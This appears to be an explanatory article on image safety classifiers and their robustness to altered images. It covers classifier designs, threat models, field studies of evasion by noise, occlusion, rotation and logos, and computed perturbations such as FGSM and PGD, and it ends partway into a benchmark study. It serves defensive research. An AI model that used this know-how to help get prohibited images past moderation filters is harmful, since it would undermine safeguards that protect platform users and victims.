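# Robustness of image safety classifiers to digitally altered images

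## What image safety classifiers do

An image safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores an image for prohibited content, such as nudity, gore or the promotion of self-harm, and blocks or flags the image when the score passes a threshold. Social networks run these classifiers on images their users upload, and companies that offer AI image generators run them on both input and output images. There are too many images for people to review by hand. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the company's tools alone generate 4 billion images a week.

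An image safety classifier estimates from a picture itself whether it is prohibited, so it can be used on pictures that nobody has catalogued. Hash matching, the standard technique for finding known illegal pictures, cannot find these because it compares the digital fingerprint of an upload with the fingerprints of material that people have already identified and verified. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) explains that platforms use both techniques to look for child sexual abuse material. To find uncatalogued material, platforms have depended on a very small number of classifiers, whose makers published almost nothing about how well they worked.

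### From pixels to a decision

A colour image file holds a grid of pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Many image models first shrink the picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers in a fixed order. A classifier is a function f that takes this array, x, and returns a score f(x), typically between 0 and 1. Training sets the function's internal numbers, called weights, and f then computes the score by arithmetic on the 150,528 inputs, without any hand-written rule such as "look for a weapon".

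The operator then picks a threshold t and flags every image for which f(x) is at least t. OpenAI's omni-moderation, for example, is a free model that developers can call from their own software. It returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm, together with a yes-or-no flag. In the documentation's example, a frame from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8. Whether the frame should stay up depends on the operator, since a film archive would keep it and an app for small children would not. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, and warns that policies that rely on particular scores may need recalibrating when it upgrades the model. Only six of the thirteen categories (sexual content, two kinds of violence and three of self-harm) cover images, so an image sent without text scores 0 for hate and harassment whatever it depicts.

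A classifier can go wrong in two ways. A missed detection is a prohibited image that scores below the threshold and passes. A false alarm is a permitted image that scores above it. Suppose that 10,000 images arrive and 100 of them are prohibited. With invented but realistic numbers, three settings of the threshold on the same model might give:

| Threshold | Prohibited images caught | Missed detections | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
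|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 200 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 97 | 3 | 1,500 | 6% |

Moving from the top row to the bottom row catches 37 more prohibited images but adds 1,480 false alarms, each of which blocks someone's photograph or takes a minute of a reviewer's time. False alarms far outnumber the extra catches because prohibited images are rare. At the middle setting, the model wrongly flags only 2% of permitted images, but seven in ten of its flags are still wrong.

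*Recall* is the share of prohibited images that a classifier catches, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high. The middle row has an F1 of 0.44.

Classifiers differ widely in how they trade missed images against false alarms. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of models that are now outdated, measured both kinds of error in detecting hateful images. Q16, a small dedicated classifier, missed 31% of them and raised false alarms on 17% of the harmless images. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model for images, missed 14% but raised false alarms on 43%. Which is preferable depends on how serious a missed image is and how many reviewers the platform employs.

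A better model, unlike a different threshold, can reduce one type of error without increasing the other. OpenAI released a new classifier for child sexual abuse material in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company estimated that on user uploads the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, so each flag would be about twice as likely to be correct.

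### Two designs

The older design is a model trained for this one task. People label images as prohibited or permitted, and training adjusts the model's weights until its scores match the labels. Training from scratch takes many labelled images, so most developers start from a pretrained image encoder. This is a network that turns an image into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that summarises the image's content. The usual choice has been CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on pairs of images and captions to give each image and its caption similar embeddings. The developer keeps the encoder fixed and trains a small layer on top. In the simplest case the score is σ(w · e(x) + b), where e(x) is the embedding of image x, w and b are the only values learned in training, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1.

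Four of the five dedicated classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested are built on CLIP. Two of them, NSFW_Detector and MultiHeaded, use the simple layer just described. Q16 compares the image's embedding with two learned text embeddings, one for morally positive content and one for morally negative content. The fourth, the filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, covers 20 sensitive concepts, and CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists CLIP as its parent model. Only NudeNet, a nudity detector, was trained entirely on its own labelled images. Sharing an encoder saves work, but a change to an image that shifts its CLIP embedding may shift the scores of several classifiers at once.

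This design is still in use. Hive's *CSAM Detection*, made with the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, converts an image or video into embeddings, deletes the original, and classifies only the embeddings, so the company doesn't have to store illegal material. OpenAI's omni-moderation is also a classifier with a fixed list of categories. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) examined it alongside two other commercial services, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch, which are also fixed-category classifiers, at least from the customer's side.

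The design's main limitation is its fixed list of categories. A detector trained on sexual images cannot detect extremist propaganda without new labels and training. People also disagree about what belongs on the list. When three annotators sorted the *UnsafeBench* images into safe, unsafe and unusable, their agreement was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The newer design uses a written policy to define unsafe content, instead of relying on a definition learned in the model's weights. It uses a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The operator gives the model the policy and an image and asks for a verdict. An encoder converts the image into a series of vectors, the language model processes them along with the words of the policy, and the output is "safe" or "unsafe", sometimes with reasons. The prompt's wording can affect performance considerably.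 In Qu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4V's F1 was 0.61 with a bare request to classify the image as safe or unsafe, and 0.68 and 0.71 with two prompts that spelled out the definitions.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) takes this furthest with SafeGuard-VL, a model that gives different verdicts on the same image under different policies. For example, it passes a sexual picture only if the policy allows sexual content. The paper's test policies look reasonable but differ widely. The most permissive allows hateful political imagery unless it contains threats or incitement against a particular person. The next most permissive forbids a hate group's emblem in a profile picture but allows a Nazi flag in a museum photograph.

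Other current examples include Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model from Meta described in *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), and SingGuard, which appeared in June 2026. However, a model that accepts a written policy may not follow it reliably. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* argues that most such models are trained on one set of categories and perform poorly on others. Performance also varies widely between models. In the comparison in *SingGuard* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter SingGuard averaged an F1 of 0.91 across six sets of test images, and the best earlier open model averaged 0.86. Llama Guard 3 Vision, from 2024, scored 0.19 on violence and 0.0025 on weapons. These low scores may partly reflect differences in policy, since a picture of a rifle breaks some policies and not others, but a platform that used the model to find weapons would have missed almost all of them.

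Vision-language models are also slower and more expensive to run than a small layer on an encoder. In 2024, GPT-4V needed about $20 and 50 minutes for 1,000 images, and although prices and speeds have changed since, vision-language models are still the slower and more expensive option. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, an October 2025 report on a model that applies written policies to text, says that the method is hard to run on all of a platform's content and that a dedicated classifier may still do better on complex risks. OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only some of the content to the larger model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that this method lets the company change a policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. Some models combine the two designs, such as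 SafeLLaVA, a vision-language model from the Korean institute ETRI with a lightweight 20-category image classifier built in.

### Where they run

Screening uploads is the oldest use. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes running Thorn's classifier on what people upload to OpenAI's products, to find abuse material that hash matching would miss. Investigators use the same kind of model to prioritize reported cases and to reduce the number of images they look at themselves.

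In an image generator, safety classifiers can check both the pictures that users supply for editing and the pictures that the generator produces. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a vision-language model that monitors both, as one of several safety layers. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts written to produce violations, and for its main model, 1.09% of them led to an unsafe image reaching the user. The system relied heavily on its filters for sexual content, where it produced a safe image for only 10.4% of prompts, blocked 89.1%, and let 0.52% through. These are good results against adversarial prompts, but they give little information about how the system handles images altered to evade the filters.

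Third, developers use classifiers to screen the images they collect for training, so that a generator has less prohibited material to learn from. OpenAI did this for Images 2.5. LAION, a nonprofit that publishes collections of captioned web images, used Q16 and NSFW_Detector to mark unsafe images in datasets of up to 5.85 billion. A missed detection at this stage has longer-lasting effects than a missed upload, because later models learn from the image.

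### The training distribution

Each accuracy figure above describes performance on a particular set of images. Training lowers the average error over labelled examples, and the developer then measures accuracy on other examples that were gathered in the same way but held back from training. The training distribution is the population these examples come from, meaning which kinds of picture occur in it and how often. The measured error rate should also apply to images that arrive after launch if they come from the same population, but it doesn't show how the classifier will perform on images from a different one.

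The function f still returns a score, because it returns one for every possible array. There are 256 to the power of 150,528 possible arrays, a number more than 362,000 digits long, and even the largest training sets hold only billions of images. Most of the remaining arrays look like television static and have no practical importance, but a great many are pictures that a person would recognise at once and that resemble nothing the developer collected.

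Even an ordinary change in the source of images can affect a classifier's performance. Qu and colleagues compared results on photographs from the web and AI-generated images. For sexual images, the Stable Diffusion filter's F1 score fell from 0.83 on the web photographs to 0.73 on the generated images. NudeNet, which had trained on real photographs, fell from 0.65 to 0.60, while MultiHeaded, which had trained only on generated images, rose from 0.69 to 0.82. The difference therefore depends on which kind of image the model trained on, and not simply on generated images being harder to classify. Developers have responded by widening the training data, and OpenAI's November 2026 classifier covers AI-generated abuse images and has a separate signal for them.

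An average can also hide poor performance on some groups of images. Rodriguez and colleagues cite the same classifier's model card, which shows that the main signal detected 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. The cause is not yet known. Unlike most suppliers, OpenAI published such a figure. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives accuracy scores only for text, and they date from September 2024, although developers use the model on images every day.

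All of these measurements assume that the people sending the images do not care what score they get. This holds for someone posting holiday photographs, but not for someone who has a prohibited picture and expects the classifier to flag it. That person can edit the file as often as they like before sending it, searching for a version that still shows the same picture to a human viewer but scores below the threshold. An error rate averaged over ordinary uploads does not measure how often such a search succeeds.

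## The attacker and the alterations open to them

An attacker's chance of getting a prohibited picture past a classifier by altering it depends on what they know about the classifier, how many attempts they have and how much damage to the picture they can accept. Security researchers state these assumptions in a threat model. A failure rate means little without one, because a classifier that blocks a single attempt by someone who knows nothing about it may still fail against someone with a copy of the model and a thousand attempts.

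The attacker has an image x that the classifier flags, so f(x) ≥ t, and attempts evasion, which means finding an altered image x′ with f(x′) < t. The altered image must also belong to C(x), the set of images that would serve the same purpose as x for the people the attacker wants to reach.

### Goal, knowledge, capability and constraint

An attacker evades an image safety classifier by getting it to label an unsafe image as safe. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, classifies evasion as an integrity violation, meaning deliberate interference that makes a system produce the predictions an adversary wants. NIST's category is broader, since it covers errors in any direction, including an attempt to get a rival's harmless photograph flagged. In evasion the attacker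 changes the input to a finished model. Corrupting the training data is a separate attack, which the taxonomy calls poisoning. If the classifier scores several categories of harm, the altered image has to score below the threshold in every category the operator enforces.

An attacker's knowledge of the classifier ranges from white-box to black-box access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the score. Anyone who downloads the Stable Diffusion filter has white-box access to it. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's answers. A score shows whether the last edit helped, while a bare decision shows much less. Developers who use a moderation service often get scores, but a user of a social network learns at most whether a post stayed up. *Old Tricks, New Models* tested its three commercial services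 with black-box access. Some attackers have partial knowledge, for example that a classifier is built on CLIP, but not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical and say white-box tests are mainly done to see how a system performs in the worst case.

Anyone who uploads an image has complete control of the file and can crop it, recolour it, cover parts of it or add noise. Attackers differ more in how often they can try. Recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to the model, according to the NIST taxonomy. Making that many queries is easy on a service that answers every request, but it may be impossible on a social network. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that the network might ban an account at its first pornographic upload. An attacker with hundreds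 of accounts can continue from another account after each ban.

The altered content must stay usable. Without this constraint, an attacker could get any picture past a classifier by painting it black. What counts as usable depends on the audience. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match. The viewers are on the streamer's side and will tolerate odd cropping or a filmed television screen as long as they can follow the fight. Someone who posts intimate pictures to humiliate a former partner needs the victim to be recognisable to an audience that has no stake in the deception. No formula determines which images belong to C(x), so researchers must either have people judge the altered images or restrict themselves to changes that plainly leave the content intact.

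### Cases at the edge of the definition

A phone may recompress a photograph before sending it and accidentally push a prohibited image's score below the classifier's threshold. This is an ordinary missed detection, because NIST's definition requires deliberate interference. A person who resends the picture because they have noticed that recompression helps is evading the classifier, even though the file is identical. Intention matters because a deliberate sender repeats whatever worked, so the error can happen more often than an operator would estimate from ordinary uploads.

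An image blurred until nobody can recognise it no longer satisfies the constraint, and a classifier is right to pass it. If a researcher blurs images more and more strongly and counts every pass as a successful attack, the measured success rate will climb towards 100%, partly because the images contain less and less to detect.

A greyscale copy of a flagged photograph counts as evasion if the classifier passes it, because people can still recognise a naked body without colour. But the change in pixel values is large. A skin-coloured pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 120 and 90 becomes about 140 in all three channels, so red falls by 60 and blue rises by 50. Similar shifts occur across the whole picture. A test that allows only a few steps of change per channel would exclude the greyscale copy.

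Reversible changes are harder to categorize. A sender might scramble a picture that the recipient has software to restore. A stranger who finds the file cannot make out the picture, but the recipient can still use it, so this is evasion. The extreme case is encryption, which defeats every image classifier equally. Including such files in a classifier's failure rate would not help measure its quality, so a test should count them separately. They also do less harm on a public platform, because people scrolling past cannot see the content.

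A newly generated unsafe painting has no original that the classifier could have flagged, so if it passes, it is a missed detection, even if its maker hoped it would pass. Gilmer and colleagues treat it as an attack, and a platform has just as much reason to worry about it as about an altered image. But an attack success rate is the share of initially flagged images that pass after alteration, so it can't be calculated without originals. If the classifier flags the painting and its maker then edits it, the usual definition applies.

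Placing a sticker in front of a camera changes the scene rather than the image file. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks physically realisable, and their examples include printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers on road signs. They also mention a man in New Jersey who, according to prosecutors, wore wigs to get fake driving licences through an identity check. A physical change has to work at different distances and angles and in different light, whereas someone who edits a file can set every pixel exactly. Pasting a picture of a sticker over part of a finished photograph is a digital alteration.

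### Does the change have to be invisible?

Much of the research on evasion concerns changes that people can barely see, if at all. Gilmer and colleagues surveyed more than fifty papers on defences and found nearly the same rules in all of them. The attacker receives an image x at random from the test data, along with a perturbation budget ε, and looks for the change δ that does the most damage:

δ* = argmax L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ < ε

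Here y is the correct label, L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. The defence's score is the share of images that the model still gets right. Many of the papers presented this as a security test. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attacker would have to play by these rules, and sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

| Type of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
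|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, with changes that nobody can detect | No compelling example found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | Compromising pictures of a particular person |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | A command to a voice assistant, hidden in an advertisement |
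| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, or any objectionable picture at all |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition |

None of these attackers needs the change to be invisible, though invisibility would help some of them, for instance by delaying discovery. An attacker who fails with an invisible change can make a visible one or start from a different picture. The paper's best-known example is the stop sign. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Many researchers had nevertheless justified work on tiny perturbations by the danger that someone would alter a sign to fool such a car.

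The usual measures of distance also correspond poorly to what people notice. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to a viewer, but for most images it is a large change by these measures. If the image is a pattern of black and white stripes one pixel wide, the shift turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. This is the largest change possible, yet the image looks the same.

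An attacker who only wants to get any prohibited picture through may not need to alter anything. Every classifier misses some images, so the attacker can submit one after another until one passes. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Many of the defences they reviewed resisted small perturbations but increased errors on unaltered images, which makes this attack easier. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this reasoning. He thought the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them, and whether different models share them.

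The case for small budgets is that a tiny change cannot alter the correct label, so a program can generate and label thousands of test images without a human judge. Goodfellow and two earlier co-authors had proposed the exercise as a toy problem for this reason, hoping that a solution would carry over to harder ones. Failing the test also shows that a classifier is insecure, whether or not real attackers would use such small changes. Let B(x, ε) be the set of images within the budget. If ε is small enough, B(x, ε) lies entirely inside C(x), because a change that nobody can see cannot spoil the picture. A classifier that fails somewhere in B(x, ε) therefore fails somewhere in C(x).

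This reply is right about failures but not about successes, because C(x) also contains the greyscale copy, the cropped copy and the copy with a cartoon face in one corner, and resistance within B(x, ε) guarantees nothing about those. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They took the best defence of the time, which nobody had broken within its budget, and altered only the background of each image, leaving the digits legible. The defended model classified none of the altered images correctly. In another test, they drew a straight line across the image at a random angle and needed a median of six queries to find an error. Tests within B(x, ε) are also less reliable than they sound, since by 2018 researchers had already broken 18 defences that had passed the evaluations in their original papers.

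Small-budget tests can therefore show that a classifier is insecure, but they are poor evidence that it is secure. The failures they find also occur in practice. In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reported that computed perturbations had got an explicit image past two commercial classifiers. For attackers who will accept visible damage to the image, Gilmer and colleagues recommended that developers withhold whole families of content-preserving changes from training, then measure the errors those changes cause. They considered this test more reliable than a search for the worst small change, though still limited.

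### Altered advertisements on Chinese social networks

Gilmer and colleagues argued mostly from examples, while Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) investigated what attackers actually do. Their paper, *Stealthy Porn*, studied pornographic pictures that carry advertising, usually for porn sites and apps, on two Chinese platforms that prohibit such images. Between March and August 2018 they collected 3,813,888 images from the forum site Baidu Tieba and 228,810 from comments on the microblogging service Sina Weibo, about 4.04 million in total.

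Malèna, the detector built to find the altered advertisements, relies on the usable-content constraint. An advertiser can spoil much of a picture but has to leave the contact details readable and some of the sexual content attractive. Malèna first looks for text or a QR code and drops any image that has neither. It then locates each person, traces the outline of the body, and runs a specially trained classifier on that region alone, so that noise or clutter elsewhere affects the result less. Finally, it submits the image to four existing detectors: the commercial services of Google, Baidu and Clarifai, and an open model from Yahoo. An image counts as an altered advertisement if Malèna finds explicit content and at least one of the four does not.

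Malèna found 4,353 such images. The four detectors each caught between 28.5% (Clarifai) and 39.7% (Yahoo) of them, and 35.6% got past all four. Most of the alterations were crude and easy to see. Noise appeared in 48.9% of the images, objects covering part of the picture in 34.8%, rotation in 24.9% and blur in 19.0%. Changes of colour, overlaid textures and semi-transparent overlays were rarer, at 3.7%, 3.0% and 1.0%. Many images combined several alterations. Yuan and colleagues applied five of these types of alteration to 250 ordinary pornographic pictures and found that each could lower the scores of both Google's and Yahoo's detectors, so the alterations are a plausible cause of the misses.

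The figure of 35.6% shows that many altered images in circulation could pass all four detectors, but it is not an attack success rate, because of how the study selected images. The study left out altered advertisements that all four detectors caught. If there were 1,000 of those and the study had counted them, the roughly 1,550 images that passed all four would make up 29% of the total. The study also counted unaltered advertisements that at least one detector happened to miss. It left out images that fooled Malèna as well as the four detectors, which lowers the figure. The figure also describes products from 2018, although *Old Tricks, New Models* shows that simple transformations still defeat commercial services in 2026.

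The researchers measured Malèna's accuracy on a separate set of 500 images that they labelled by hand, half of them altered advertisements. It flagged 233 images, 212 of them correctly, for a precision of 91% and a recall of 85%. It missed 38 advertisements, 26 of them because it failed to find the text. The false alarms included comics, athletes, and close-ups of hands and feet.

This 91% precision cannot hold for the full collection. Malèna wrongly reported 21 of the 250 other images, or 8.4%. At that rate it would have raised about 340,000 false alarms among 4.04 million images, yet it reported only 4,353. Either the labelled images were unusually difficult, or somebody removed false alarms before the final count. In either case, the 91% is little help in estimating what share of the 4,353 were genuine.

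Yuan and colleagues also searched the images they had collected for invisible perturbations, meaning pictures that looked unaltered but passed all four detectors, and found none. To check that Malèna could detect such images, they generated 200 that Yahoo's model passed as safe, and Malèna detected 196 of them. They concluded that the advertisers probably relied on a fixed set of editing tricks. If so, a defender can collect examples of those tricks and train on them, which would help at least until the advertisers change their tricks.

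The advertisers used simple techniques but posted in large volume. The largest campaign used 1,325 images, 1,238 of them variants of a single picture, and posted them from 1,314 accounts. The advertisers had hijacked some of the accounts in the study from ordinary users. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved, while 399 of the 472 on Weibo were still active. A limit on attempts per account would not have stopped an operation of this size.

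The practice may also have been partly regional. Yuan and colleagues found only six such images among 80,000 from popular posts on Twitter. They attribute the difference to China's stricter ban on explicit content, which gives advertisers there more reason to disguise it.

### Field evidence since 2018

Nobody appears to have repeated this count on a social network, and the later evidence about prohibited images is mostly descriptive. GNET (2022), a research network on extremism and technology, described accounts that covered terrorist images and videos with emojis, watermarks or pictures of flowers, and pro-ISIS accounts that put the BBC News logo on a propaganda video. The logo is a clever choice because real broadcasters show clips of the same videos, so a filter that blocked every clip would also block the news. Some variants are aimed instead at tools that match uploads against known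 files. VOX-Pol's *Using AI to monitor the internet for terror content is inescapable* discusses these tools and mentions hundreds of visually distinct versions of the 2019 Christchurch attack video. Those versions show that people make such edits in bulk, but not how classifiers handle them.

People also hide text in images. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) drew on 5,000 toxic items from Twitter, Instagram, Weibo and Tieba, and found that users evaded text filters by posting screenshots of their messages, usually with visual interference added. Newer moderation models do not solve this problem. *Making MLLMs Blind* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that vision-language models acting as moderators may fail to read text that people can read easily.

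The best later measurements come from phishing, where criminals copy well-known websites to steal passwords and some detectors classify pages by their appearance. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) obtained the pages that one company's working detector could not classify with confidence. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the rest included 100 deliberate evasions, which used methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. The gradient in the paper's title measures how each input number affects a classifier's score, and is usually the basis of an optimised perturbation. Apruzzese and colleagues also searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved computed perturbations.

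Their explanation is that an attacker uses whichever working method takes the fewest resources. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team also submitted a solution first, so it may have had the better attack if time matters more than queries.

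In a larger study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran detectors on 451,000 real phishing sites and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some attackers had removed the logo or changed its colours, and one had written Facebook's name in capitals. Others had removed the login form that a detector looks for, or used a logo that the model confused with a harmless one. This is stronger evidence than the 2022 sample, which contained only pages that a detector had classified with low confidence. That sample would have missed any perturbation that made the detector classify a page as safe with high confidence.

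If phishers succeed with crude edits, people who send prohibited images have even less need for subtle ones. A phishing page has to deceive its viewer, so visible damage is risky for the attacker, whereas the viewer of a pornographic advertisement doesn't mind a grainy picture.

Recent work on image moderation makes the same assumption. *VModA* (2025) proposes a moderation system built on vision-language models that is explicitly designed for simple tactics, not sophisticated evasion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients.

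The more technical attacks are still relevant. An attacker without access to gradients can run a similar search by trying random edits and keeping the best, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes for malware. If defenders block the crude edits, the easiest attack that still works may be a computed one. Successful invisible changes leave little for an investigator to notice, so a few attackers could already be using them without appearing in any of these studies.

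## Small changes computed to cause an error

An optimised perturbation is a small change to an image that a program computes to make a particular model err. The altered image usually looks the same to a person, but the model's score can change from almost certainly prohibited to almost certainly safe. There is little evidence that people who send prohibited images use these perturbations. Researchers use them to find out how badly a classifier can fail, and many published robustness figures come from them.

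The search described in the previous section is for the change δ, within the perturbation budget ε, that makes the model's error L, called the loss, as large as possible. For an image whose correct label is "prohibited", the usual loss is L = −log f(x), so any change that raises the loss lowers the score f(x). For example, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. Evasion succeeds as soon as the score drops below the threshold, even if the loss could rise further.

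### Measuring the size of a change

The budget needs a measure of distance, and the choice of measure affects which alterations count as small. Researchers usually rescale pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1 and then apply one of two measures to the n numbers in δ:

L∞: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|

L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single number. With ε = 0.01, all 150,528 numbers in the image may change, but none by more than 2.55 steps out of 255. Most image files store whole numbers, so in practice the limit is two steps. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance extended to 150,528 dimensions. It combines the changes across the whole picture, so an attacker with an L2 limit can concentrate the change in a few places.

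A change that moves every number by 0.01 has an L∞ distance of 0.01 and an L2 distance of 3.88. Turning five black pixels white has almost the same L2 distance, 3.87, but an L∞ distance of 1. The greyscale copy from the previous section is far outside either budget. Converting a whole picture of that skin colour to greyscale would move it by an L2 distance of about 71.

### One step or many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a very cheap way to search, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

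δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL is a list of 150,528 slopes, one for each number in the image. Each slope measures how fast the loss rises as that number rises. The sign function keeps the direction of each slope and discards its steepness. FGSM therefore raises a pixel value by the full budget wherever that increases the loss, and lowers it by the full budget everywhere else. A single backward calculation through the network gives all the slopes at once. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a counterpart for L2 budgets, which divides the gradient by its own length instead of taking signs:

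δ = ε · ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂

With this version, the pixels that affect the loss most also change the most.

The slopes are exact only at the original image, and they may be quite different a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recalculating the slopes after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. If a step moves a number more than ε from its original value, the projection Π enforces the budget by moving it back to the nearest allowed value. Researchers often start from a random point within the budget and repeat the search from several of these points, in case one start leads to a poor result.

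In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much PGD's results depend on its starting point. They restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images of handwritten digits and small objects, and the final losses were nearly the same each time. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from the small networks of the time, and they wrote that nobody can be certain an attack has found the worst change. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, because an attack may miss a change that would cause an error.

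DeepFool, another common method, searches for the smallest change that flips the decision. It divides the gap between the current score and the threshold by the slope, which is how fast the score changes as the image changes. The result would be the distance to the threshold if the slope were constant. DeepFool changes the image by that amount, recalculates and repeats until the decision flips.

### Why random noise does so much less

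A linear model makes the difference between computed and random changes easy to calculate. Suppose that a classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in an image by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The classifier flags the image if the final score, σ(s), is at least 0.5, which happens when s is at least 0. Let every weight be either +0.001 or −0.001 and the L∞ budget be 0.01.

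To lower s as far as possible, the attacker subtracts 0.01 from each number with a positive weight and adds 0.01 to each number with a negative weight. Each change lowers s by only 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, but all 150,528 changes together lower it by about 1.5. An image that started at s = 1 (a score of 0.73) ends at about s = −0.5 (a score of 0.38) and passes.

Now suppose that the attacker tosses a coin for each number and moves it up or down by 0.01 at random. Each move still changes s by 0.00001, but about half of them raise it and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical size of what remains grows with the square root of the number of moves:

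√150,528 × 0.00001 ≈ 388 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.004

The score stays between about 0.730 and 0.732. The two changes are equally large by either measure of distance and equally hard to see, but the computed one is 388 times as effective. Repeating the coin tosses hardly helps, because lowering s by even 0.02 would take about eight million attempts on average.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, in general, the worst change moves s by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The effect of a computed change therefore grows with n, while that of random noise grows with √n, so the gap between them is wider in models with more inputs. DeepFool estimates the smallest change that causes an error, which can be calculated exactly here. The smallest L∞ change that takes s from 1 to 0 is 1 ÷ 150.5, or 0.0066, which is less than two steps out of 255.

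A linear model's slopes are the same everywhere, so FGSM finds the worst possible change to an image in one step. When Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The images had only 784 pixels, so the attack needed a budget of 0.25, but the digits remained legible. The researchers also trained a neural network on digits with random noise added, to see whether it would learn to resist computed changes. It misclassified 86.2% of the FGSM images when trained with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 89.4% when trained without noise.

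Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same explanation to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by computing exactly where a network's output bends along a line through an image. The original image and its FGSM copy lay on different linear pieces, and the output bent more often along the FGSM direction than along random ones. The linear example therefore shows how tiny changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail. The bends are also a reason to prefer PGD, which recalculates its direction at each step, to a single-step method like FGSM.

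### Seven open classifiers under attack

The most direct test of these methods on image safety classifiers is *UnsafeBench*, which Qu and colleagues presented at the ACM's computer security conference, CCS, in October 2025. They drew up 158 search terms from eleven categories of prohibited content in an OpenAI policy, and used them to retrieve pictures from the web, through LAION-5B, and AI-generated pictures from Lexica, an online gallery. Three of the researchers labelled 12,932 images and discarded 2,786 that they could not judge, such as blurred pictures or illegible text. This left 6,098 safe images and 4,048 unsafe ones. Even the safe images came from searches for unsafe content, so many are probably borderline, and a classifier's decisions on them may be easier to flip than its decisions on holiday photographs.

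Qu and colleagues tested the robustness of seven models with public weights: the five conventional classifiers described earlier, plus LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two general vision-language models with about 7 billion parameters each. They could not include GPT-4V because OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to the model's gradients. For each model, they drew 500 images that it had classified correctly, repeated the draw three times, and altered every image within an L∞ limit of 0.01.

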